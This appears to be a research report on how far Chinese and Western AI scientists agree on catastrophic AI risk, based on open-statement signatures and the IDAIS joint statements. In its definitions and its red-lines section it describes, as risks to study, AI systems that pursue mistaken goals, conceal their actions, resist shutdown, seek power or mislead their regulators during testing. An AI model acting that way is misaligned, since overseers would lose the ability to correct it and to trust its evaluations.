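# Agreement between Chinese and Western AI scientists on catastrophic risk: the evidence

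## What agreement on catastrophic risk means and how it could be measured

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI causes society-wide or global harm. Scientists in North America and Europe have publicly argued about this risk for years, and some of the best known think it includes human extinction. Since about 2020, some eminent computer scientists in China have voiced similar fears, and several have signed warnings about extinction alongside Western colleagues. The most prominent is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, the only scientist in China with a Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

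Journalists have described less concern about AI in China than these warnings suggest. A Taipei Times columnist (2025) wrote that loud voices were urging caution in the US and Europe, but that in China this chorus had been "largely muted, until now", when some experts were starting to question the country's rush into AI. *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (The New York Times, 2026) drew mostly on polls of the general public, government plans and consumer habits, whereas the warnings came from a handful of senior scientists, so both pictures may be accurate. Whether Chinese and Western AI scientists agree depends on which people one compares and what they would be agreeing about.

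### The dangers in question

Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that involves human extinction or permanent disempowerment. A cyberattack that cut off a large country's electricity for a month would be catastrophic but not existential.

Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm, for example in cyberattacks or biological weapons, whereas in an accident nobody intends the harm. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish "malicious use" from "malfunctions", and they place loss of control among the malfunctions. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, makes nearly the same distinction, using *lanyong* (滥用) for intentional misuse and *wuyong* (误用) for accidents. Both words could be translated as "misuse", which would hide the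 distinction. Zhang wants law and public opinion to deal with misuse, and rigorous evaluation and supervision throughout development to prevent accidents.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. It can fail even when nobody gives a bad instruction. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. A far more capable system with a mistaken goal might conceal its actions or resist shutdown to keep pursuing that goal.

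Loss of control is the hardest of these terms to define. Bengio and colleagues use it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) sets an earlier version of that definition beside the one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which has a lower threshold because it requires only that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) complained that the term covers a "very wide spectrum", and on a literal reading it would include a chatbot that gets around one of its own restrictions. The evaluation group Apollo Research has proposed three bands of severity: harmful deviations that stay below national consequences,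 severe damage that people can still contain with difficulty, and permanent loss of control. Even permanent loss of control need not mean extinction, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) includes futures in which humanity survives but is marginalised indefinitely.

Chinese speakers use the term "loss of control" (失控, *shikong*) at least as loosely as English speakers do. In a 2022 speech, Zhang Bo said that people had expected to lose control of machines only once machines approached human intelligence, but had "already lost control" while the machines were still rudimentary. He was talking about how hard neural networks are to control, and his remark doesn't imply that a takeover is imminent. Two scientists can therefore both say they worry about loss of control but mean events of very different scale.

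### Five things to agree on

Agreement on catastrophic risk can concern any of five points:

- **Existence:** could AI cause a catastrophe at all?
- **Likelihood:** how probable is one?
- **Cause:** would it come from misuse, misalignment, or something else?
- **Date:** is the danger a matter of years or of generations?
- **Remedy:** what should scientists, companies and governments do?

People often agree that a risk exists but disagree about how likely or urgent it is. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a major Chinese state-affiliated think tank accepts that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans at most cognitive work) could lead to loss of control. But it ranks the risk as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it thinks such an event is unlikely in the near term. Recording only the first judgement would overstate the think tank's concern.

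Chinese scientists also disagree about how soon AGI could arrive. Gao Wen, the director of a major Chinese AI laboratory, co-wrote a 2021 paper on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or builds its successors. He and his co-authors concluded that the default result would "inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures. But *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) reports that Gao described AGI as a distant possibility at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, while Yao and Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory, argued for an urgent shift of research toward safety.

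It can be difficult to tell whether scientists disagree about what would cause a catastrophe or only describe it in different words. Zhang Bo has warned of catastrophic consequences if AI develops "subjective consciousness", while Bengio and colleagues define the dangerous capabilities purely by a system's outputs and their effects, and take no position on whether AI is conscious. Logogram suggests that Zhang's phrase probably stands for long-term goals, awareness of the system's own situation and strategic planning, which are close to what Western researchers worry about too. Only a question that spelled out the mechanism could show whether the two views differ.

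People who otherwise agree can differ over remedies, and sometimes one person supports two different remedies. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. In a 2025 interview, Huang gave no sign of regretting the signature but argued for building stronger defences rather than making AI less powerful. Scientists can also reach agreement by leaving out the contested part. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), to which Chinese and Western researchers contributed, sets out shared priorities for technical research and expressly excludes research on AI policy. Its glossary warns that different authors use "non-equivalent definitions" of the key terms.

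Western scientists disagree among themselves about catastrophic risk, so any comparison with Chinese scientists is between two ranges of opinion. Some of the experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite find human extinction plausible. Others think AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

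Suppose that in both China and the West, half of AI scientists put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and half put it at 20 percent. The two groups agree as groups, even though a Chinese and a Western scientist picked at random would have a 50 percent chance of giving estimates that differ by a factor of 20. Now suppose instead that 10 percent of scientists in one group and 60 percent in the other give the higher estimate. If only those scientists sign warnings, the signatories from both groups will have the same view, and someone who looks only at signatures will miss the difference between the groups. This is a selection effect, which arises because the signatories are not a random sample of scientists. A good measurement would put the same question to random samples of both groups and report the full distribution of answers. Showing that views are converging would require these answers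 from at least two dates.

### Elite scientists, working scientists and officials

Elite scientists are the few senior figures who sign international statements and advise governments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to the concerns of a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Some of those scientists now have prominent roles in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that represents China abroad on AI safety. The label "elite scientists" doesn't fit everyone CnAISDA elevates, since they include not only Yao but also Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy.

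Working scientists are the many researchers and engineers who publish papers and build models. Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026) reports that visitors to leading Chinese laboratories in spring 2026 asked to meet core researchers and found that many of them were interns. Most were doctoral students on placements of one or two years, with full access to data and computing power. Such people are unlikely to be invited to closed meetings with Turing Award winners, and nobody can infer their views from those of the professors who are invited.

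Officials have to weigh the danger against the state's other aims. Chinese policy advisers often repeat a Communist Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Officials can also change their position without any scientist changing theirs. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the July 2026 World AI Conference, argues that decision makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant, low-priority issue while Chinese models lagged. Now that those models are approaching the frontier, China's leaders have more reason to show foreign audiences that they share their concerns.

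There is some reason to expect elite scientists in China to influence officials. Senior academics fill government advisory bodies there, as Sheehan points out, whereas technology executives often dominate the American debate. But the scientists' influence on officials reveals little about what the doctoral students who train the models believe.

A fourth group, people in China who are sceptical about AI in general, gets confused with these. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, finds a growing number of them in the media, policy, academia and science. They worry about hype, poorly coordinated deployment, jobs and general social and safety problems. Someone who thinks AI is overhyped may therefore consider an AI catastrophe unlikely, so counting sceptics would not measure concern about catastrophe.

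### Who counts as a Chinese AI scientist

Sorting scientists by workplace, nationality or the country of their first degree can give different answers. Yao was born in China, spent thirty years at American universities and returned in 2004 to teach at Tsinghua. Zhou Bowen worked for IBM in the US for more than a decade. By workplace, both are Chinese scientists today but would have counted as American for much of their careers. A researcher who studied in Beijing and now works in San Francisco is Western by workplace but Chinese by education, and Logogram calls the question of whether such a person is "Western" somewhat meaningless.

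Whether scientists are classified by workplace or by first degree affects the result. Workplace best indicates a scientist's current incentives and which government might listen to them. First degree is a better indicator of early training, and it may be all that a survey records. A survey that sorts by first degree could therefore count many researchers who live in California as Chinese. Agreement is also harder to interpret when scientists have worked on both sides of the Pacific, because two scientists who spent years in the same departments may share a view that their colleagues at home do not.

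### *Anquan* and "controllable"

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety, which concerns harm in general, and security, which usually implies an adversary. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the context leaves the meaning open, and the newsletter ChinAI does the same in the title of its translation, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The English terms can change too. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, which the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) describes as a possible sign of narrowing priorities.

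This ambiguity can mislead English readers. China's early rules on recommendation algorithms required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations to stop politically sensitive content and content that infringed citizens' economic or social rights. A reader who saw only "safety evaluation" might imagine tests for dangerous capabilities. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) observes that China defines AI risk more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security than Western governments do. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of the state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". That argument is about the state, whereas a Chinese computer scientist who writes about *anquan* may mean alignment, data protection or censorship. Counting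 how often the word appears cannot show which meaning is intended.

"Controllable" (可控, *kekong*) is also ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, also writing for DigiChina, notes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Senior leaders have called for "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" AI for years, and Sheehan thinks they meant national security and sovereign control over the technology. Arcesati thinks recent official uses of *shikong* ("loss of control") are closer to the fear of AI systems running amok, but she doubts that they show concern about alignment. In a party journal essay from the same week, she sees a broader idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power. This overlaps with what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, in which people give up control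 by relying too heavily on AI.

### Why agreement among experts might matter

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the standard account of how experts can change what states do (*International Organization*, 1992). He used the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

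When governments do not understand a problem, such as damage to the ozone layer, they ask specialists to explain it and predict the effects of different actions. The specialists' answers then shape what each government believes its interests are. If members of the network gain positions in several governments, or one government persuades another, states may coordinate their policies without being forced to.

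By this standard, scientists who agree only that a danger exists agree on little. Haas's shared causal beliefs correspond to agreement on cause, and the common policy project to agreement on remedy. Scientists who weigh evidence by different standards could also draw very different estimates of the danger's likelihood and date from the same experiments. But a community may not need to be tightly knit. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) found that the American experts who helped create a shared international understanding of nuclear arms control were several factions united against common rivals. This is an encouraging precedent for adversaries, although the community was American and its ideas had to spread abroad.

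Haas thought that the distribution of power limits what experts can achieve. One study in the same volume, on economic planning after the Second World War, found that expert agreement was possible only in areas removed from political conflict, and advanced AI is now at the centre of the rivalry between the US and China. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, adds that most later research looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases, which makes it hard to say how often the mechanism works. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security think tank at Yao's university, treats AI risk as something people construct, and argues that being able to turn one's own definition of risk into an unquestioned "scientific consensus" is a form of power. Haas saw control over knowledge the same way. The commentary still favours cooperation on AI safety, but a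 Chinese official who shares its view of scientific consensus might take a joint warning by scientists as a bargaining position.

Another problem with public statements is preference falsification, in which people misrepresent their beliefs because of pressure or reward. Logogram expects prominent Chinese experts to avoid contradicting party guidelines, but to speak fairly freely where the leadership has not yet settled on a view. Western scientists also have employers, funders and reputations to consider. Every available kind of evidence has at least one of these problems, and each covers a different set of people.

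| Kind of evidence | Population it observes | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures on open statements | Mostly elite scientists who chose to sign | Belief that a danger exists, sometimes support for a remedy | Selection effect |
| Jointly written statements and reports | Elite scientists and invited specialists | Wording on causes and remedies that both sides accept | Vague wording can hide disagreement |
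| Surveys | Working scientists, if the sample is good | The spread of views on likelihood and date | Low response rates, translation, unclear nationality |
| Interviews and speeches | Mostly elite scientists, some company staff | Reasoning about cause, date and remedy | Preference falsification |
| Research and company practice | Working scientists and their employers | Where effort and money go | Funding and regulation also drive the choices |
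| Official texts | Officials | The state's priorities and chosen remedies | Ambiguous terms such as *anquan* |

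## Chinese signatures on open statements about extinction risk and superintelligence

Scientists in China signed at least four open statements about advanced AI that Western organisations published between March 2023 and October 2025. The statements warn of different dangers and propose different remedies, so what a signatory agreed to depends on the statement.

### The four texts and who signed them

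The earliest of these statements was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The dangers listed in the letter range from propaganda and job losses to loss of control of civilisation.

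Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was a signatory, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo by MIRI, an American research institute that works on the dangers of superintelligence. Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also signed. *Chinese experts back call by Musk, others for pause in AI race*, a South China Morning Post report reprinted by Communications Today, names five more signatories in mainland China and Hong Kong: Cai Hengjin of Wuhan University, Zhang Yizhe of Nanjing University of Science and Technology, Alfonso Ngan of the University of Hong Kong, and the start-up heads Zhao Yaxiong and Chen Yongli.

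These three people gave very different reasons for signing, which the list of signatories does not show. Cai thought humanity had only "a couple of years" before AI grew beyond what people could imagine. Zhang Yizhe wanted large companies to coordinate their work on language models, worried about lost jobs, and said he did not agree with everything in the letter. Ngan talked mostly about students using ChatGPT and the time universities needed to adapt their assessments.

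The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At launch, TechNode counted more than 370 signatories, including three Chinese experts: Zeng Yi, Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who is also at Tsinghua. The list now has at least one more researcher from a Chinese institution, Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute.

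The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. A red line here is a specific prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The signatories urged governments to agree on such prohibitions, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Four Chinese names appear on the front page: Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* adds five more among its initial signatories:

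- Tang Jie, the founder of the AI company Z.ai
- Huang Tiejun
- Xianyuan Zhan
- Liang Zheng, vice dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua
- Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing

Four Chinese organisations also signed: Z.ai, which Tang founded; the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Huang chairs; the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, where Zeng is dean; and the Shanghai AI Research Institute. Because of these ties, the first three add little evidence beyond the individual signatures.

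The most recent of the four is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that this will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported more than 800 signatories at launch, including Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. The Future of Life Institute has since listed 134,015 signatures, but anyone can sign, so the total is weak evidence of support among scientists.

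Only the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement commits its signatories to a claim about extinction. The Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement mentions extinction in its preamble, at the end of a list that begins with economic obsolescence. The Red Lines appeal does not use the word, and its examples include engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment and growing difficulty in controlling AI. Yao's signatures are therefore weaker evidence of a belief in extinction risk than Ya-Qin Zhang's, although Yao has spoken of existential risk elsewhere.

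### Counting people instead of signatures

Together, these lists and reports record 22 signatures from 15 prominent people at institutions in mainland China or Hong Kong. Nine of the 15 are AI researchers. The other six are two policy scholars, the head of a safety organisation, two start-up executives and an engineering dean. Five of the AI researchers account for 12 of the signatures.

| Signatory | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Red Lines, September 2025 | Superintelligence, October 2025 |
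|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named at launch |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Not named | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Xianyuan Zhan | Not named | Yes | Yes | Not named at launch |
| Huang Tiejun | Yes | Not named | Yes | Not named at launch |
| Andrew Yao | Not named | Not named | Yes | Yes |

The count of fifteen is a minimum, because the pause letter drew 31,810 signatures and some less prominent Chinese researchers may be among them. The general part of the Red Lines list also includes a few people at mainland institutions who are not counted here, such as a professor at Guangzhou University and the founder of a Beijing law firm. Forged names are unlikely to have inflated the count much. The Center for AI Safety confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, and the Future of Life Institute checks signatures by email, filters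 out duplicates and has its staff review them.

The signatories overlap, so a new statement does not always mean new supporters. Four of the nine prominent Chinese signatories of the Red Lines appeal had already signed one of the 2023 texts. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who signed the superintelligence statement, had both signed the Red Lines appeal a month earlier, so the later statement added no new name to the 15. Several of these signatories, including Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Zeng, have also signed statements from the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.

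Western lists overlap too. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known Western scientists who warn about AI, all signed the last three statements. Repeated signatures are some evidence that a person's concern has lasted. Ya-Qin Zhang signed three statements from May 2023 to October 2025, while AI systems changed a great deal, but his signatures are evidence of concern from only one Chinese scientist.

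Yao, Tang and Xue signed only the 2025 statements. They may have become more concerned since 2023, or the organisers of the earlier statements may not have asked them to sign.

### Who is missing

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of three leading Western developers, signed the extinction statement. Senior technical staff also signed, including Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. The three Chinese experts counted among the signatories at launch all worked at Tsinghua or the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and none ran a company developing large models.

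Tang Jie's signature on the Red Lines appeal is an important exception. Tang founded Z.ai, which develops the GLM language models, and signed both as its founder and, in effect, through the company. This partly reverses the usual contrast between Chinese and Western companies, because Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign the appeal and neither did their companies as organisations. But no signatory lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance or Moonshot as an employer, and these companies build many of China's strongest models.

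The difference is larger among ordinary staff. About thirty Red Lines signatories give Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI as their employer, and most are researchers or engineers. Tang is the only signatory from a major Chinese model developer. The signatures are therefore some evidence of what working scientists at a few Western laboratories think, but almost no evidence of the views of their counterparts in China.

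Three signatories in 370 is 0.8 percent, and scientists in China almost certainly make up a far larger share of the world's leading AI researchers. If their share were even 10 percent, a list that represented every country proportionally would have had about 37 Chinese names. Taken at face value, the shortfall suggests that Chinese scientists are much less worried than Western ones.

The small number of Chinese signatories on the extinction statement may instead reflect who was invited. An American non-profit organised the statement, in English, and confirmed some signatures through personal contact. Two of the three Chinese signatories came from the same university. The third, Zeng, had co-written a 2020 article on overcoming barriers to cross-cultural cooperation in AI ethics, as TechNode pointed out. This pattern is consistent with invitations spreading through existing acquaintances,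 but doesn't prove that they did. Other Chinese scientists might also have declined invitations because they disagreed with the statement, or because they did not want their names on an American organisation's text. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many Chinese scientists the organisers invited and how many refused.

People in China have no obvious reason to sign a petition to the US government, so a lack of Chinese names on one would not be evidence of indifference. *Pacing the Frontier*, for example, asked the US government to support international cooperation on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Zhong (2026), in *全球超千名AI从业者联名请求美国支持AI安全国际合作* on the Chinese technology site IT168, reported that 1,134 people working at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other frontier companies signed it in July 2026.

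### How much a signature or a silence reveals

Signatures can be informative even when silence is not, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that half of 1,000 scientists are worried about an AI catastrophe. Before learning whether a particular scientist signed a statement, one should put the probability that they are worried at 50 percent.

Now suppose that 30 percent of 500 worried scientists sign, and 10 percent of 500 unworried ones. An unworried scientist might sign as a favour to a colleague, or because the text also mentions milder dangers. Then 150 of the 200 signatories are worried, so a signature raises the probability that a scientist is worried from 50 to 75 percent.

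Signing may also bring rewards, such as invitations abroad or a reputation for responsibility. If these rewards persuade 25 percent of the 500 unworried scientists to sign, the signatories will include 125 unworried scientists and 150 worried ones. About 55 percent of signatories (150 of 275) would then be worried, so a signature would be very weak evidence that a scientist is worried.

Suppose instead that the organisers reach few people, and only 3 percent of the worried scientists and 1 percent of the unworried sign. A signature is as informative as in the first case, because 15 of the 20 signatories are worried. But 485 of the 980 scientists who do not sign are also worried, so not signing lowers the probability that a scientist is worried only from 50 to 49.5 percent.

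If signing is risky, a signature is stronger evidence that the signatory is worried. Suppose that half of 1,000 scientists are worried, and that fear of disapproval cuts the signing rates to 10 percent of the worried and 1 percent of the unworried. Then 50 worried scientists and 5 unworried ones would sign, and a signature would raise the probability that a scientist is worried from 50 to 91 percent.

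| Invented case | Worried who sign | Unworried who sign | Chance that a signatory is worried | Chance that a non-signatory is worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signing | 30% | 10% | 75% | 44% |
| Signing is rewarded | 30% | 25% | 55% | 48% |
| Few people are reached | 3% | 1% | 75% | 49.5% |
| Signing is risky | 10% | 1% | 91% | 48% |

The general rule is Bayes' theorem. In terms of odds (the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false), a signature multiplies the odds that a scientist is worried by the ratio of the two signing rates:

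odds after signing = odds before signing × (share of worried who sign ÷ share of unworried who sign)

The ratio is 3 in the first and third cases, 1.2 when signing is rewarded, and 10 when it is risky. The rule also assumes that people decide separately. If two colleagues sign because a third asked them to, their signatures are weaker evidence than two independent ones. This may apply to the Chinese signatories, who are closely connected.

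The extinction statement probably reached few Chinese scientists, so the absence of any particular one from the list is almost no evidence about that scientist's beliefs. It is harder to know whether signing in China is rewarded or risky. Yao, Xue and Zeng all have leading roles in China's AI safety network, CnAISDA, so they have evidently not lost official favour by signing. In February, China Daily published an interview with Zeng, *Superintelligence development* (2026), that mentioned the superintelligence statement and its support among AI pioneers. State media would be unlikely to do this if the subject were forbidden. This evidence does not show that a junior engineer at a Chinese company could sign as safely as a famous professor.

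### A priority, a pause and a conditional ban

The four texts make very different demands. Signatories of the extinction statement agree only that the risk should be a priority, so they can still oppose every existing proposal for regulating AI. The pause letter called for immediate action against a specific class of systems. The Red Lines signatories want an international agreement, but the organisers expressly avoid endorsing particular prohibitions, leaving their content to scientists and diplomats. The superintelligence statement specifies what it would prohibit and the conditions for lifting the prohibition.

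In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the American blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the superintelligence statement as more prescriptive than the 2023 extinction statement, which declared a priority, but less so than the 2023 pause letter, since it does not call for pausing AI now. He signed both statements but had declined to sign the pause letter, which he considered deeply flawed. Stuart Russell, who also signed the superintelligence statement, went further and said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

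How restrictive the conditional ban seems depends on when one expects superintelligence. Mowshowitz points out that many of the statement's loudest critics do not expect it within the next few years, in which case a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect development in that time. A Chinese scientist who thinks superintelligence is decades away could therefore sign without agreeing to slow China's current work. A Western signatory who expects it in three years would be asking for something much more drastic. The two would agree on the principle, but their signatures would not reveal that they expect superintelligence at very different times.

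Scientists who supported one statement did not necessarily support another. Ya-Qin Zhang endorsed the extinction statement in 2023 and the conditional ban in 2025, but neither signature shows he would have backed a six-month pause. Huang backed the pause but later emphasised stronger defences.

*Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), a Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence study led by Zeng, surveyed 566 people in China anonymously online just after the pause letter appeared. It also found that people could be concerned about AI without supporting a pause. About 27 percent supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6 percent wanted to pause all research on large models. About 31 percent opposed a pause, and 30 percent thought it would not work. Yet 91 percent wanted a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance for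 every large model used in social services, as did 83 percent of those who opposed the pause. The respondents were not a random sample, and someone can support such a framework because of privacy or bias without fearing a catastrophe. But the answers do show that opposing a pause is poor evidence that someone opposes regulation.

In December 2026, International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI Before It Slips Beyond Human Control* reported that Chinese AI researchers were pushing back against calls from Altman and Amodei to slow development, and preferred targeted safeguards. A scientist could take that position and sign both the extinction statement and the Red Lines appeal without contradiction.

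Signing also does little to constrain what a company builds. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). One of the example red lines on the appeal's website would prohibit systems that can significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Z.ai did not endorse that example by signing the appeal, and its plan might not break the rule, since its staff could authorise the training. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei likewise signed the extinction statement and went on to build far more powerful models.

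## Joint statements and reports by Chinese and Western scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) held five meetings between October 2023 and April 2026. Each ended with a joint statement whose text the Chinese and Western scientists had agreed on themselves. By contrast, Western organisations wrote the open statements on extinction and superintelligence, so Chinese scientists could only accept or refuse the wording.

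### How the dialogues work

Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, organised the first meeting with Russell's research centre and the Ditchley Foundation at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. In *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), FAR.AI said the purpose was to prevent worst-case outcomes, including human extinction, so scientists who thought that prospect absurd had little reason to attend.

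The Safe AI Forum, which began as a FAR.AI project, has run the later meetings with local partners. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence co-hosted the Beijing meeting. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, were the partners for the Shanghai meeting.

Participants usually finish the statement before they show it to politicians. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that participants in Beijing agreed on the statement on the first day and presented it on the second to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI. In Venice, policy experts joined after the scientists had developed the text, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Ya-Qin Zhang, who is a founder of IDAIS and so not a neutral judge,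 said there that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements when writing policy.

A signature does not prove that someone helped draft the statement. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined the Venice meeting with the policymakers and signed too. Geoffrey Hinton signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, yet Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes July 2025 as apparently Hinton's first visit to China, so he probably took part remotely. Not everyone who attended signed. IDAIS names Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the prominent people at the Shanghai meeting but not among the signatories, although two of Zhou's researchers signed.

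Twenty-five people at Chinese institutions signed the first four statements a total of 43 times, counting Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, who lists no affiliation. Seven of them are also among the 15 prominent people in mainland China and Hong Kong who signed open statements, so IDAIS adds 18 names. Some come from companies that were missing from the open statements. Li Hang, then head of research at ByteDance, signed in Beijing, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the model developer StepFun, signed in Shanghai. Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Moonshot signed any of the four.

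The dialogues also include some scientists outside the elite. Three research scientists from Shanghai AI Laboratory signed at least one statement, as did assistant professors at Tsinghua and Peking University. But these signatories are not typical working scientists. Yang Yaodong of Peking University, for example, runs an alignment laboratory, and five of the 15 Chinese signatories in Shanghai worked for the two host institutes.

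### The five statements

| Meeting | Main danger | Timescale | Main remedies | Signatories at Chinese institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, October 2023 | Misuse and escape from human control | "In the coming decades" | Registration, audits, shutdown of systems that cross red lines | 4 of 19 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Misuse and loss of control | "Within our lifetimes" | Five red lines, enforced partly through access to markets | 13 of 24 |
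| Venice, September 2024 | Loss of control and malicious use | "At any time" | Emergency plans, safety cases, verification | 11 of 31 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception and loss of control | Warning signs already present | Safety assurance, verifiable red lines, safer designs | 15 of 32 |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Within a year for cyberattacks | Testing, delayed release, restricted access | At least 2 |

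The Ditchley participants said that malicious people could use AI to spread misinformation and perhaps soon to develop weapons of mass destruction. They also said that future systems might escape human control, and that even aligned systems could destabilise or disempower existing institutions. They believed that together these dangers might amount to an existential risk.

CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) sets out the participants' proposals. Governments would register models above a capability threshold (including open-source copies), monitor large data centres, and require independent audits of leading developers. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut it down at once, along with every copy. The participants also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

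The Ditchley statement left the red lines undefined. Five months later in Beijing, the participants proposed five, which appear in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- No AI system should be able to replicate or upgrade itself, or build others of similar or greater ability, unless humans explicitly approve and help.
- No AI system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
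- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The rule on deception protects the other four, because a regulator who tests a system for dangerous behaviour learns little if the system can behave well during the test and differently afterwards.

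To enforce the red lines, the Beijing participants wanted every country to register large models and training runs and to adopt rules that met a global standard. International auditors would check each country's rules, and countries that failed the audit would lose access to global markets for their AI. Developers would have to show through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems would not cross the red lines.

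IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, proposes that governments set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be approaching a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument intended to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check the safety case, and monitoring would continue after release.

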